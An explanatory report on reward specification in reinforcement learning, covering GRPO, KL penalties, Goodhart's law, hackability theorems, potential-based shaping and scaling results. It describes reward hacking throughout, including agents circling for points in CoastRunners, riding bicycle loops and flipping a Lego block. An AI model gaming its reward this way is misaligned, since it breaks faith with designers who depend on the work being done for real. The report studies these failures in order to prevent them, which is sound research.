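# Reward specification in reinforcement learning: fixed, learned and adversarial rewards

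## What is a reward, and in what three ways can it be specified?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system makes attempts, receives a number called the reward for each one, and adjusts itself so that later attempts get higher rewards. Researchers have used it to train programs that play backgammon, Go and video games, robot controllers and, in recent years, language models. Reward specification is the decision about where the reward will come from. It needs care because training raises the reward even if the reward doesn't measure what the designers intended.

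### Agents, policies and returns

The learner is called the agent, and everything it acts on is called the environment. At each step, the agent observes a state and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward. The agent chooses its actions according to a policy, which gives the probability of each possible action in every state.

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses a thermostat as a small example. The state is the room's temperature, say 65°F, and the action is to turn the heater on or off. The reward is 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of a 70°F target, and 0 otherwise. At first the policy switches the heater on and off more or less at random, and the temperature swings. Heating a cold room and leaving a warm one alone earns more reward, so over many episodes the policy gradually shifts towards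 doing that. Physics determines how fast the room warms, and the agent can exploit this but not change it.

One run of states, actions and rewards is a trajectory, and its return is the sum of its rewards, usually with a discount on the later ones:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now adds about 0.35 to the return. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return, so a good policy may take an action with a low immediate reward if it leads to higher rewards later.

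Reinforcement learning for a language model uses a simplified version of this scheme. The prompt is the state, the whole response is the action, and the reward is a single score given at the end. The next prompt comes from a dataset and does not depend on the previous response, so there is no chain of states, and with only one reward there is nothing to discount. Unlike a thermostat that learns from scratch, a language model can already write fluent text when reinforcement learning begins.

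A response can also be treated as a series of actions. Liu's course notes *Reward Learning* treat each token (the word or fragment of a word that a model generates in one step) as an action, and the prompt plus the text so far as the state. The training algorithm must then divide one final score among perhaps hundreds of tokens, with no information about which of them contributed to it, a difficulty that is hidden when the whole response counts as one action. Models that search the web or run code for many steps before a grader scores the result are closer to the classical setting, though their reward also often comes only at the end.

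### The true objective and its proxy

The true objective is what the designers want. They can seldom compute it, so they train on a proxy reward that they can compute. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the gap with a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose each clean room is worth 1 point to the owner, but the proxy gives 1 point for the attic and nothing for the other rooms. A robot that cleans only the attic scores 1 on both the proxy and the true objective, while one that cleans the bedroom and the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 2 on the true objective. Training on this proxy therefore favours the first robot, even though the owner would prefer the second.

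Reward hacking and over-optimisation are easily confused. Reward hacking is behaviour that gains the policy proxy reward without serving the true objective. Over-optimisation is a stage of training in which further gains in the proxy lower the true objective. A chatbot that pads its answers because the reward favours length is hacking its reward from the first padded answer. If its factual accuracy also improves enough to outweigh the padding, the true objective is still rising and over-optimisation has not begun.

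*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines hacking more narrowly, counting a policy as hacking only if it earns less true reward than a base policy, such as typical human driving. Suppose that during training, true quality starts at the base policy's level of 50, climbs to 70, and then falls to 60 and on to 45, while the proxy rises throughout. Over-optimisation begins at the peak of 70, but under this definition hacking begins only when quality drops below 50. The rest of this report uses the broader meaning, behaviour that earns reward without serving the objective, because it also covers tricks that do damage while overall quality is still rising.

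Over-optimisation also differs from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task, by the same measure. In over-optimisation, as Lambert explains, the model gets better at the proxy on new examples too, but the proxy is a flawed measure of the intended goal.

### How a score changes the policy

Most reinforcement learning on language models uses policy-gradient methods. At each step, the current policy generates some responses, something scores them, and the optimiser changes the model's parameters to make the better responses more probable and the worse ones less probable. The change for each response is the direction in parameter space that would make that response more likely, multiplied by a number for how good the response was.

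The reward affects the optimiser only through that number. The optimiser does not need information about how the score was produced, or how it would have changed if the response had been slightly different. Engineers can therefore replace a person's rating with a ten-line program or a neural network without changing the rest of the algorithm.

A raw score is a noisy measure of how good a response was, because some prompts are easier than others. Training methods therefore usually subtract a baseline, which is a typical score for that prompt, and use the difference, called the advantage. The update makes responses that score above the baseline more likely and those that score below it less likely. Subtracting a baseline reduces the noise without changing the average direction of the update, as long as the baseline does not depend on the response. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard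 method for training early chat models, estimates the baseline with a second network that is typically about as large as the policy.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), which describes a mathematics model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced a cheaper way. Its method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples a group of responses to the same prompt and lets the group supply its own baseline:

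advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose a checker scores eight sampled responses to a mathematics problem, giving 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Two of the eight are right.

- The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25.
- The standard deviation is √(2 × 6)/8 = 0.433.
- Each right answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73.
- Each wrong answer gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or about −0.58.

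The two positive advantages and the six negative ones sum to zero. Every token in a response receives that response's advantage, so a muddled step in a correct response becomes more probable along with the other tokens.

Rarer successes are reinforced more strongly. If only one of the eight responses had been right, its advantage would have been +2.65, and each of the others would have received −0.38. This is useful when the one success is a real solution to a hard problem. But if all eight responses were wrong and one passed only because of a flaw in the checker, that response would also receive +2.65.

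If all eight responses to a prompt earn the same reward, each reward equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give the probability of such a unanimous group as p^G + (1−p)^G, where G is the group size and p is the policy's success rate on the prompt. With eight responses, the probability is under 1% for a problem the policy solves half the time and about 66% for one it solves one time in twenty. On Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured solve rates, they put the overall share of unanimous groups at 44%. The training system in *DAPO* (2025) discards unanimous groups and samples more prompts until the batch is full of mixed ones.

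Researchers disagree about whether to divide by the standard deviation. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves this step out, so in the example above right answers get +0.75 and wrong ones get −0.25. Bay and Yearick prove that, for right-or-wrong rewards, the size of a prompt's update is proportional to the group's standard deviation under GRPO and to its square under Dr. GRPO. Other things equal, a prompt with one success in eight gets an update 66% as large as that of an evenly split prompt under GRPO, and 44% as large under Dr. GRPO. Critics of the division regard the extra weight it gives to prompts with mostly right or mostly wrong answers as a bias. Lambert sees a drawback in removing the division, because the model may learn the most from prompts with one success among many failures.

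### Keeping the policy near where it started

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) observe in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the policy with the highest expected reward puts all its probability on the single best-scoring response, or shares it among the responses that tie for best. Without a constraint, this procedure therefore tends to make the model's responses less varied than we want. Even with a flawless reward, a model asked for a poem about the sea would produce the same excellent poem every time.

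The common countermeasure is a penalty on drift from a reference policy, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning began. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the drift. Write π for the current policy and π₀ for the reference policy; then

KL(π ‖ π₀) = the average, over responses y drawn from π, of log[π(y)/π₀(y)]

It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π comes to favour responses that π₀ would rarely write. If the reference policy splits evenly between two responses and the trained policy splits 90 to 10, the divergence is about 0.37 (in natural logarithms). The KL-penalised objective is then to maximise

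average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where β sets the price of drift. This objective has an exact solution. The best policy gives each response a probability proportional to

π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

where r(y) is the response's reward. Korbak and colleagues read this as Bayesian updating, with the reference policy as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence.

The best policy depends strongly on β. Suppose the reference policy writes one kind of response 10% of the time, and that kind earns a reward of 1 while everything else earns 0. The best policy writes it 23% of the time when β is 1, 45% when β is 0.5, and over 99.9% when β is 0.1. Only the ratio of reward to β matters here, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

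The r in the formula is the proxy reward, which limits what the penalty can do. Two responses with the same score and the same reference probability end with the same probability, even if one got its score by doing the task well and the other by exploiting a flaw in the proxy. The penalty suppresses such exploits only to the extent that the reference policy rarely produced them.

PPO normally subtracts the penalty from the reward at each token, while GRPO in its original form adds it to the training loss; *DeepSeekMath* used a coefficient of 0.04. Lambert reports that many recipes for training reasoning models now omit the penalty. In those runs, the objective doesn't discourage the policy from moving away from its starting point, so it matters more that the reward is correct.

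### Three places a reward can come from

A fixed reward comes from a hand-written rule or program that stays the same throughout training. Examples are the thermostat's two-degree band and the score in a video game. For language models, the program is usually a verifier, which compares a final answer with the answer key or runs code against unit tests. Training on such rewards is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

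Designers use a learned reward when they can recognise good work but cannot write a rule for it. They train a reward model on judgements, typically people's choices between pairs of responses, and usually freeze it before training the policy against it. AI-generated judgements can replace the human ones, which Liu notes changes the source of the labels but not the algorithm. A language model that grades responses according to a written prompt is also a learned reward because, although anyone can read the prompt, trained weights still produce the score.

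An adversarial reward comes from a discriminator, a classifier that learns to distinguish the policy's outputs from reference examples and keeps learning as the policy changes. The policy earns reward for outputs that the discriminator classifies as reference examples.

| Kind of reward | Data it needs | Does it change as the policy changes? | Who can inspect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | None for a bare rule; answer keys or unit tests for a verifier | No | Anyone with the code can read the rule itself |
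| Learned | Human or AI judgements, such as comparisons or ratings | Usually not; designers freeze it first | Anyone with the model can test it on examples, and anyone with the labels can audit them; the weights do not read as a rule |
| Adversarial | Demonstrations or other reference examples, plus fresh outputs from the policy | Yes, throughout training | Whoever runs the training, by testing saved copies; each copy describes only one moment |

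The last column should not count for too much, because a rule that anyone can read may still have unforeseen consequences. For example, Skalse and colleagues mention a boat-racing agent that exploited an ordinary game by spinning in circles to collect power-ups and ignoring the race.

One training run can use several kinds of reward at once. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) multiply a fixed reward by an adversarial one to train a model to fix bugs. The reward is zero if a patch fails its unit tests, and otherwise it is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a human wrote the patch.

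Reward models that designers retrain periodically fall between the learned and the adversarial kinds. In the scheme that *DeepSeekMath* describes, trainers update the reward model because an old one may no longer be able to supervise the policy after it has changed. Each round, they retrain the reward model on new data built from the policy's latest outputs, mix in 10% of older data, and continue training the policy against the updated model. They also reset the reference policy to the current one, so the KL penalty measures drift only since the last round.

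A retrained reward model differs from a discriminator in how the policy's outputs are labelled during training. The reward model learns from judgements of quality, and a judge may well prefer the policy's latest response to everything that came before. A discriminator learns to identify where each output came from, so the policy's outputs are its negative examples however good they are. Liu describes a classifier for robots that begins as a learned reward, trained on examples of successful and unsuccessful states. It becomes an adversarial reward once the designers start adding every state the policy visits to the unsuccessful examples, to stop the policy from fooling it.

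## Why can raising an imperfect reward lower what was wanted?

The general principle is called Goodhart's law. In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) credits the better-known wording to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the law with school exams. Students who know more usually score higher, but if enough depends on the result, some students cheat, which raises their scores without increasing what they know.

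Selecting for a high score can give a worse result than the score suggests, for two reasons. Part of the score may be luck, so that the top scorer is good but not as good as its score. Strong selection may also reach cases, such as cheating, where the score and the goal diverge. Cheating can turn the gain from selection into a loss, whereas ordinary luck only reduces it.

### Selection on noise

Suppose each candidate answer has a true value V, and the proxy scores it as U = V + X, where X is an error. V and X are independent standard normal variables. We draw 100 candidates and keep the one with the highest score.

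- The score U has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41.
- The largest of 100 standard normal draws averages 2.51, so the winner's expected score is 1.41 × 2.51, or about 3.5.
- V and X have the same distribution, so on average each supplies half of the winner's score. The winner's expected true value is about 1.8.

Selecting on V directly would have found a candidate with a true value of 2.5, so the noise lowers the winner's true value by about 0.7. The winner's score is also twice its true value. But noise of this kind cannot explain a decline, because the winner's expected true value still rises with the number of candidates, to 2.3 with 1,000 and 2.7 with 10,000.

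Nor does the picture change much if the error depends on the true value, provided that the two are jointly normal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, show that under strong selection each extra point of score brings about

(a + c) ÷ (a + b + 2c)

points of true value, where a is the variance of the true value, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. In the example a and b are 1 and c is 0, which gives one half. The fraction can be negative: with a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, each extra point of score costs a quarter of a point of true value. But the relation is a straight line, so such a proxy does harm from the first step. A true value that first climbs and then falls needs some other cause.

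Strathern's sentence can hold even when selection is only beneficial. In this case, which Majka and El-Mhamdi call benign, the correlation between score and true value among the remaining candidates shrinks towards zero as the cut-off rises, but their average true value keeps increasing.

### Heavy-tailed error

Very large errors are extremely rare when errors follow a normal distribution. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x. Incomes and financial returns are common examples.

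Now suppose that, in addition to the normal error, one candidate in 10,000 triggers a scoring glitch. The glitch adds at least 100 points, in heavy-tailed amounts, and good and bad candidates are equally likely to trigger it.

| Candidates | Winner's expected true value, normal error only | Winner's expected true value, with rare glitches |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.76 |
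| 1,000 | 2.29 | 2.07 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 1.00 |
| 100,000 | 3.10 | about 0 |

With few candidates, there is usually no glitch, and selection works as before. Among 100,000 candidates, about ten have glitches, and the one with the largest glitch wins, though its true value is no better than average. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves more generally that if the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, selecting for an ever higher score brings the expected true value back to the average of the unselected candidates.

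El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough warning threshold for errors that follow a power law. Selecting candidates by a proxy may become counter-productive once we keep a smaller fraction of them than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the overall correlation between the proxy and the objective. Even with a correlation of 0.99, the threshold is about 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

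A KL penalty does not remove the problem, because it can stay small when a policy occasionally gets a very high reward. Suppose that under the reference policy the chance of a reward above t is 1/t³, so it scores above 1,000 once in a billion responses. A new policy that does so in 1% of its responses raises the average reward by about 15, with a KL divergence of only 0.15. A policy that instead scores above a million once in 100,000 responses raises the average by the same amount, with a divergence of only 0.0003. If the reward has a light tail, where the chance of exceeding t is e^(−t), each of these policies raises the average by about 10 but has a divergence of about 10.

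Kwa and colleagues prove that when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with arbitrarily small divergence from the reference. If true value is light-tailed, policies that close to the reference cannot have much more true value than it does. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, although it means only that training failed to increase true value. The theorem shows that such policies exist but does not show whether training will find one.

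Their tests suggest that current reward models are not like this. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each of two open reward models, and 16,000 sequences written by a chat model with the larger of the two. Most of the reward distributions looked roughly normal, and one was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with extreme rewards. If a policy produced the highest-reward sequence they found in 1% of its outputs, its divergence would be 13.35 and its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. They could not search every possible sequence.

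A bounded reward can't become extremely large, but a verifier that gives 0 or 1 can still give 1 for a wrong answer. Clipping rewards can also distort the task. As Kwa and colleagues point out, a share-trading agent with clipped rewards has no incentive to limit very large losses.

Over-optimisation does occur in experiments, so if reward models' errors are light-tailed, something else must be responsible. Kwa and colleagues suspect dependence between error and value, and give an example where the proxy is right on average at every level of true value. In it, true value is standard normal. Answers worth between −1 and 1 receive a normal error with a standard deviation of 2, and all other answers are scored at their exact value. Answers that score at least 1 are worth 0.74 on average, while those that score at least 3 are worth only 0.34. High scores come mostly from mediocre answers with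 large positive errors, because excellent answers receive no error that could raise their scores.

Something similar is likely when the proxy is a trained model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how strong optimisation pushes a policy towards outputs that the evaluator's training data barely covered. On those outputs, superficial features that once correlated with quality can dominate the score, so the error is no longer random noise around the truth.

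### Hackable pairs of rewards

All of this concerns particular distributions of error. Skalse and colleagues ask whether any imperfect proxy could be safe whatever the optimiser does. Write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the expected returns of a policy π under two reward functions. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

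In words, some change of policy raises one reward and lowers the other. If there is no such change, the pair is unhackable.

Two rewards can be hackable even if they rank every single action in the same order. Take a choice between three actions:

| Action | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 9 |
| C | 10 | 10 |

Both columns rank C first, B second and A last. A policy that picks A or C with equal probability has an expected reward of 5 on each measure. A policy that always picks B has a proxy reward of 9 and a true reward of 1. Moving from the mixture to B therefore raises the proxy reward by 4 and lowers the true reward by 4. This happens even though the proxy ranks A, B and C correctly, because its reward for B is far too high and the gaps between rewards matter when policies can randomise.

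The main theorem shows that few pairs of rewards are unhackable. A reward is trivial if it gives every policy in the set the same return, and two rewards are equivalent if they rank all the policies in the set identically. The theorem applies to any environment with finitely many states and actions, provided the set of policies contains an open set. Roughly, this means that around some policy in the set we can adjust all the action probabilities slightly, in any direction, without leaving the set. Under these conditions, two non-trivial rewards can be unhackable only if they are equivalent. In a one-step choice like the one above, equivalence requires the proxy to be the true reward multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant, so any other non-trivial proxy is hackable.

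The set of all randomised policies meets the condition, as does the set of nearly deterministic policies. The set of policies whose return is within some margin of the best also meets it, so ignoring bad policies does not help.

Skalse and colleagues prove that useful unhackable proxies do exist for finite sets of policies. Suppose the cleaning robot must commit to a definite list of rooms, and its owner values all three rooms equally. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is then unhackable, because no list scores higher than another on the proxy while being worth less to the owner. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a condition in their proof: the policies' visit counts, which record how often each policy takes each action in each state, must not all lie on one line. With only two policies, for instance, a second reward can only rank them as the first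 does, reverse that ranking or tie them.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict and that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". The definition counts a pair of reward functions as hackable however small the loss of true reward, and however unlikely anyone is to find the two policies. It is also symmetric, so it includes behaviour with low proxy reward and high true reward. They remark that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, so it hardly matters that the proxy wouldn't reward it for doing so.

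### Where the path turns

Karwowski and colleagues follow the path of an optimiser instead of comparing arbitrary policies. They represent each policy by its occupancy measure, which lists the discounted frequency of each action in each state. Multiplying each frequency by the corresponding reward and adding the results gives the policy's expected return. The possible occupancy measures form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces, usually in many dimensions. Each reward function corresponds to a direction through this solid, and the angle between two directions measures how far the rewards disagree.

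For a single choice between three actions, the solid is a triangle with an action at each corner. The true rewards are still 0, 1 and 10, but the proxy gives 0 for A, 10 for B and 9 for C. The angle between the two rewards is 60 degrees. The policy starts with equal probabilities and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest.

1. At first the optimiser takes probability from A and gives it to B and C. The proxy rises from 6.3 to 9.5, and the true reward rises from 3.7 to 5.3.
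2. Then A has no probability left, and the path has reached an edge of the triangle. The proxy can now rise only if probability moves from C to B. It gains its last half point, and the true reward falls to 1.

If the angle between the two rewards is under 90 degrees and the starting policy lies inside the solid, the first stretch of the path raises both the proxy and the true reward. At a boundary the path has to turn, and the new direction may lower the true reward. The true reward can therefore rise and then fall, a pattern that noise could not produce. Each later stretch gains less proxy reward per unit of movement, and the risk of lowering the true reward grows as that gain shrinks.

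A hackable pair of rewards does not always lead to a fall in the true reward. With the earlier proxy, which gives 9 for B and 10 for C, the path from equal probabilities reaches the same edge at nearly the same place, then turns towards C, and the true reward climbs to 10. The path does not pass through the policies that demonstrated hackability.

To measure how often the true reward falls, Karwowski and colleagues ran experiments in small artificial environments, including grids of up to 14 by 14 squares and random environments of up to 512 states. They drew pairs of random rewards and blended them to make proxies at different distances from the true reward. In 19.3% of cases, the true reward rose and then fell. This figure depends on how they sampled the rewards, so it doesn't estimate the rate in real applications, but it shows that the effect can occur without contrived rewards.

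They also derive a stopping rule that provably avoids the fall. It requires an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, and ends training when the proxy's gain per unit of movement drops below a threshold set by that limit. In both versions of the triangle, with the exact angle as the limit, the rule stops training at the edge. This prevents a fall to 1 in one version and a rise to 10 in the other. In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

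### How much a safe reward would have to specify

A fall in true reward is not always a disaster. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask when an extremely capable optimiser would leave us worse off than having none. In their model, the designer first fixes a proxy over outcomes. The agent then learns exactly which outcomes it can bring about and selects the policy whose outcomes score highest on the proxy.

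An untrained robot that moves at random falls over, which is useless but harmless. An extremely capable robot that pursues a random goal rearranges the world to suit that goal, and almost no such arrangement is good for us. Catastrophe here means performance below a threshold that lies between the performance of these two robots.

Their simplest case shows why a safe proxy needs so much information. Suppose that one outcome in 1,000 is safe, that one in a million will turn out to be attainable, and that we want a safe result at least half the time. The designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be attainable, so the proxy must put a trustworthy outcome on top in each of a million possible situations. Each situation takes about 4 bits, by the formula

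0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.001) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.999) ≈ 4

The proxy must therefore carry at least 4 million bits of information about the true reward. That is only half a megabyte, so the strength of the argument depends on how large the two factors really are. Marklund and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that maintains a company's software. They suppose, without measurements, that one outcome might take terabytes to specify and that the designer might need millions or billions of alternatives.

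The most questionable assumption is that each outcome's value is independent of all the others. Under this assumption, telling the agent that one blackout is bad gives it no information about the next, whereas reward models are useful largely because they generalise. A second theorem allows perfect generalisation within clusters of similar outcomes. The requirement remains large if the outcomes in a cluster tend to be attainable or unattainable together, but shrinks if a capable agent can nearly always reach some member of a good cluster. The model also assumes that nobody corrects the proxy after the agent starts to act. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether the results extend to systems that train for a while and then run with frozen weights.

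Limited optimisation does better in the same model. Under a mild condition, any amount of information about the true reward, however small, allows some proxy and some strength of optimisation to beat the uninformed starting point. This result, called Goldilocks' law, doesn't specify the right strength. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gets closer to an answer with a related model, in which true rewards are normally distributed and the designer has M pairwise comparisons. The largest possible gain grows with the square root of either the permitted KL divergence from the reference policy or roughly the logarithm of M, whichever is smaller. Once the gain reaches the limit set by the data, moving further from the reference policy brings no benefit. If every response is relevant to every prompt, going from a thousand comparisons to a million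 raises that limit by less than 40%.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) refines the idea of catastrophe by measuring harm against the value the world would have had if nobody had deployed the agent. A robot that knocks over a vase falls slightly below that baseline, while an agent that undoes most of what people have built falls far below it. Hackability doesn't distinguish these cases because it compares policies only with each other.

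### What training actually reaches

Training visits a tiny fraction of the possible policies, along a path that depends on the starting model and the algorithm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) therefore distinguishes three quantities: the largest gap between proxy and true reward anywhere in a class of policies, the gap that a particular optimiser encounters, and the largest fall in true reward along that path. The hackability theorem concerns what the class contains and does not quantify the last two.

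Strictly speaking, the theorem does not cover language models, because it requires a set of policies that contains an open set. The space of all policies has separate dimensions for the next token after every possible text. These far outnumber a model's parameters, so the policies the model can represent contain no open set. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that every imperfect proxy is hackable for a language model, but any given proxy could still be hackable.

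In policy-gradient training, an output's influence on the update is proportional to its current probability. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that if the proxy reward is wrong only about outputs that the initial policy almost never produces, then for a limited time training on the proxy gives nearly the same policy as training on the true reward, even with exact gradients. In practice, an output that is never sampled has no direct effect on the update, so a one-in-a-billion output with a huge reward is hard to find by policy gradients. GRPO also limits the damage from finding one such output, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If all the other responses in the group score 0, the high-scoring response gets the same advantage whether its reward is 10 or 10 million.

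Some errors in the proxy reward even help training. When a policy already produces a mediocre output often, training can make that output more likely still and stall progress towards a better but rarer one. If the proxy scores the mediocre output too low, training moves past it sooner. Shang and colleagues built measures of reward-model accuracy that weight errors by their likely harm. These measures usually predicted the trained model's performance better than ordinary accuracy did, though sometimes still weakly.

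The proofs assume a simplified policy and a single prompt. They guarantee protection against mis-scored outputs only if the starting model is unlikely enough to produce them, and the maximum probability allowed shrinks exponentially with training time. An exploit that is harmless in a short run may therefore dominate a long one, and a starting model that already produces it occasionally has very little protection.

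## How are rewards written by hand, and how do agents exploit them?

A reward for a game or a robot can be as simple as 1 for success and 0 for everything else, which researchers call a sparse reward. Because it does not specify how to succeed, the agent is free to find methods that nobody thought of. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the example of Move 37, which surprised human experts when DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played it against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

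An untrained agent may never succeed, though, and until it does, every attempt earns the same 0. Suppose a robot in a grid must make 20 correct moves in a row, with four directions to choose from each time. Moving at random, it succeeds about once in a trillion attempts. In *Beyond Scripted Search*, Li, Tan and Wang (2026) trained simulated pairs of robot hands on ten tasks such as catching, stacking and pouring. With the same training set-up, the trained policies succeeded 1.4% of the time on average when success was the only reward, and 91.8% of the time with the best dense rewards the researchers found.

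A dense reward gives credit for partial progress, often at every step. For example, it might increase as the agent's fingertips approach a cup. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) point out that a reward can both define the task and provide "bread crumbs" that help the agent learn it. In many exploits, the agent collects these intermediate rewards without doing the task.

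### The CoastRunners boat

In the boat-racing computer game CoastRunners, most players try to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats. However, the game does not directly reward progress round the course. Players score by hitting targets along the route. For *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), OpenAI researchers used this score as the reward, assuming it would reflect how well an agent raced.

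The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its movement to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, but it still scored 20% more than human players on average, and more than it could have by completing the course normally.

The code worked correctly. A player trying to win the race hits targets while going round the course, so the score looks like a reasonable measure of racing. The score stops measuring racing when targets reappear close together and the agent has no other reason to finish. OpenAI suggests that a very small amount of human feedback might have prevented the circling.

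### Bonuses that cancel around a loop

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting the reward each time the circle took it towards the goal.

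Adding such bonuses to a base reward is called reward shaping. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduce the bicycle's problem to a row of four positions with the goal at the end. Each step earns a reward of −1, except the step into the goal, which earns 100.

| Reward | Step forward | Step back | Forward and back again | Straight to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
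| Base reward | −1 | −1 | −2 | 97 |
| Bonus of 3 for each step forward | +2 | −1 | +1 | 106 |
| Bonus of 3 forward, penalty of 3 back | +2 | −4 | −2 | 106 |

If the agent gets a bonus for stepping forward but no penalty for stepping back, it earns 1 each time it goes forward and back. It can repeat this forever, so it earns the most by never reaching the goal. With a matching penalty for stepping back, the round trip loses 2, as it did under the base reward, and each step forward still earns an immediate bonus.

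Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, give the general form of a safe bonus. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and for a move from s to s′ adds

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the last row of the table, the discount factor γ is 1 and the potential rises by 3 from each position to the next. Over three steps, the discounted bonuses are

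[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the two ends remain. If γ is 1 and the path returns to its starting state, the ends cancel too and the loop earns nothing. If γ is below 1, the term for the final state shrinks to zero as the path gets longer, which leaves −Φ(s₀). (Where episodes end, the designer sets the potential of the end state to zero.)

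The bonus therefore changes every policy's return from a given starting state s₀ by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so the ranking of policies stays the same. Klassen notes that near-optimal policies also remain near-optimal. Ng and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions about the environment, any additive bonus that lacks this form may change which policy is best. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* trace the result that bonuses of this form preserve optimal policies to a 1975 paper by Porteus.

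The best potential would be the true value of each state, which is the return an optimal agent gets from there. Learning would then be easy, but a designer who knew those values would have little need to train an agent. A rough estimate is still useful. In a grid world where four moves in five go as intended, Ng and colleagues estimated the return from each state as the negative of its distance to the goal, divided by 0.8.

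According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful applications of reinforcement learning in robotics have used bonuses that are simpler than potential-based rewards but may change the best policy.

Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy under the base reward even when that reward is wrong. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) treats the CoastRunners targets as a badly designed shaping reward for a boat that was supposed to finish the race. On that reading, the designer could reward finishing and replace the targets with a potential based on distance along the course, so that a circle in the lagoon earns nothing. But in OpenAI's experiment the target score was the whole reward, so adding a potential-based bonus to it would have left circling just as attractive.

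Krakovna and colleagues describe another base reward that no such bonus could fix. Researchers wanted a robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm flipped the block over. A better reward would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block, but these conditions are obvious only once somebody has seen the failure.

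### Capability and sudden drops in true reward

Krakovna and colleagues warned that a good algorithm may find an intricate exploit that a poorer one would miss. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this idea in four simulated environments: road traffic, a government's response to COVID-19, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed proxies, of three types:

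- A misweighted proxy includes the right concerns in the wrong proportions, such as too small a penalty for harsh acceleration.
- An ontological error replaces one measure of a concept with another, such as commute time with average speed.
- A scope error measures the right thing in too small an area, such as traffic speed only near a junction.

Pan and colleagues varied the agent's capability mainly by changing the size of the policy network, by a factor of between 100 and 10,000 depending on the environment. They also varied the length of training, the precision of the agent's actions and the quality of its observations, each in one environment. As the networks grew, the true reward fell for five of the nine proxies. In four of these cases it dropped suddenly at some size, as the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour. They call these drops phase transitions.

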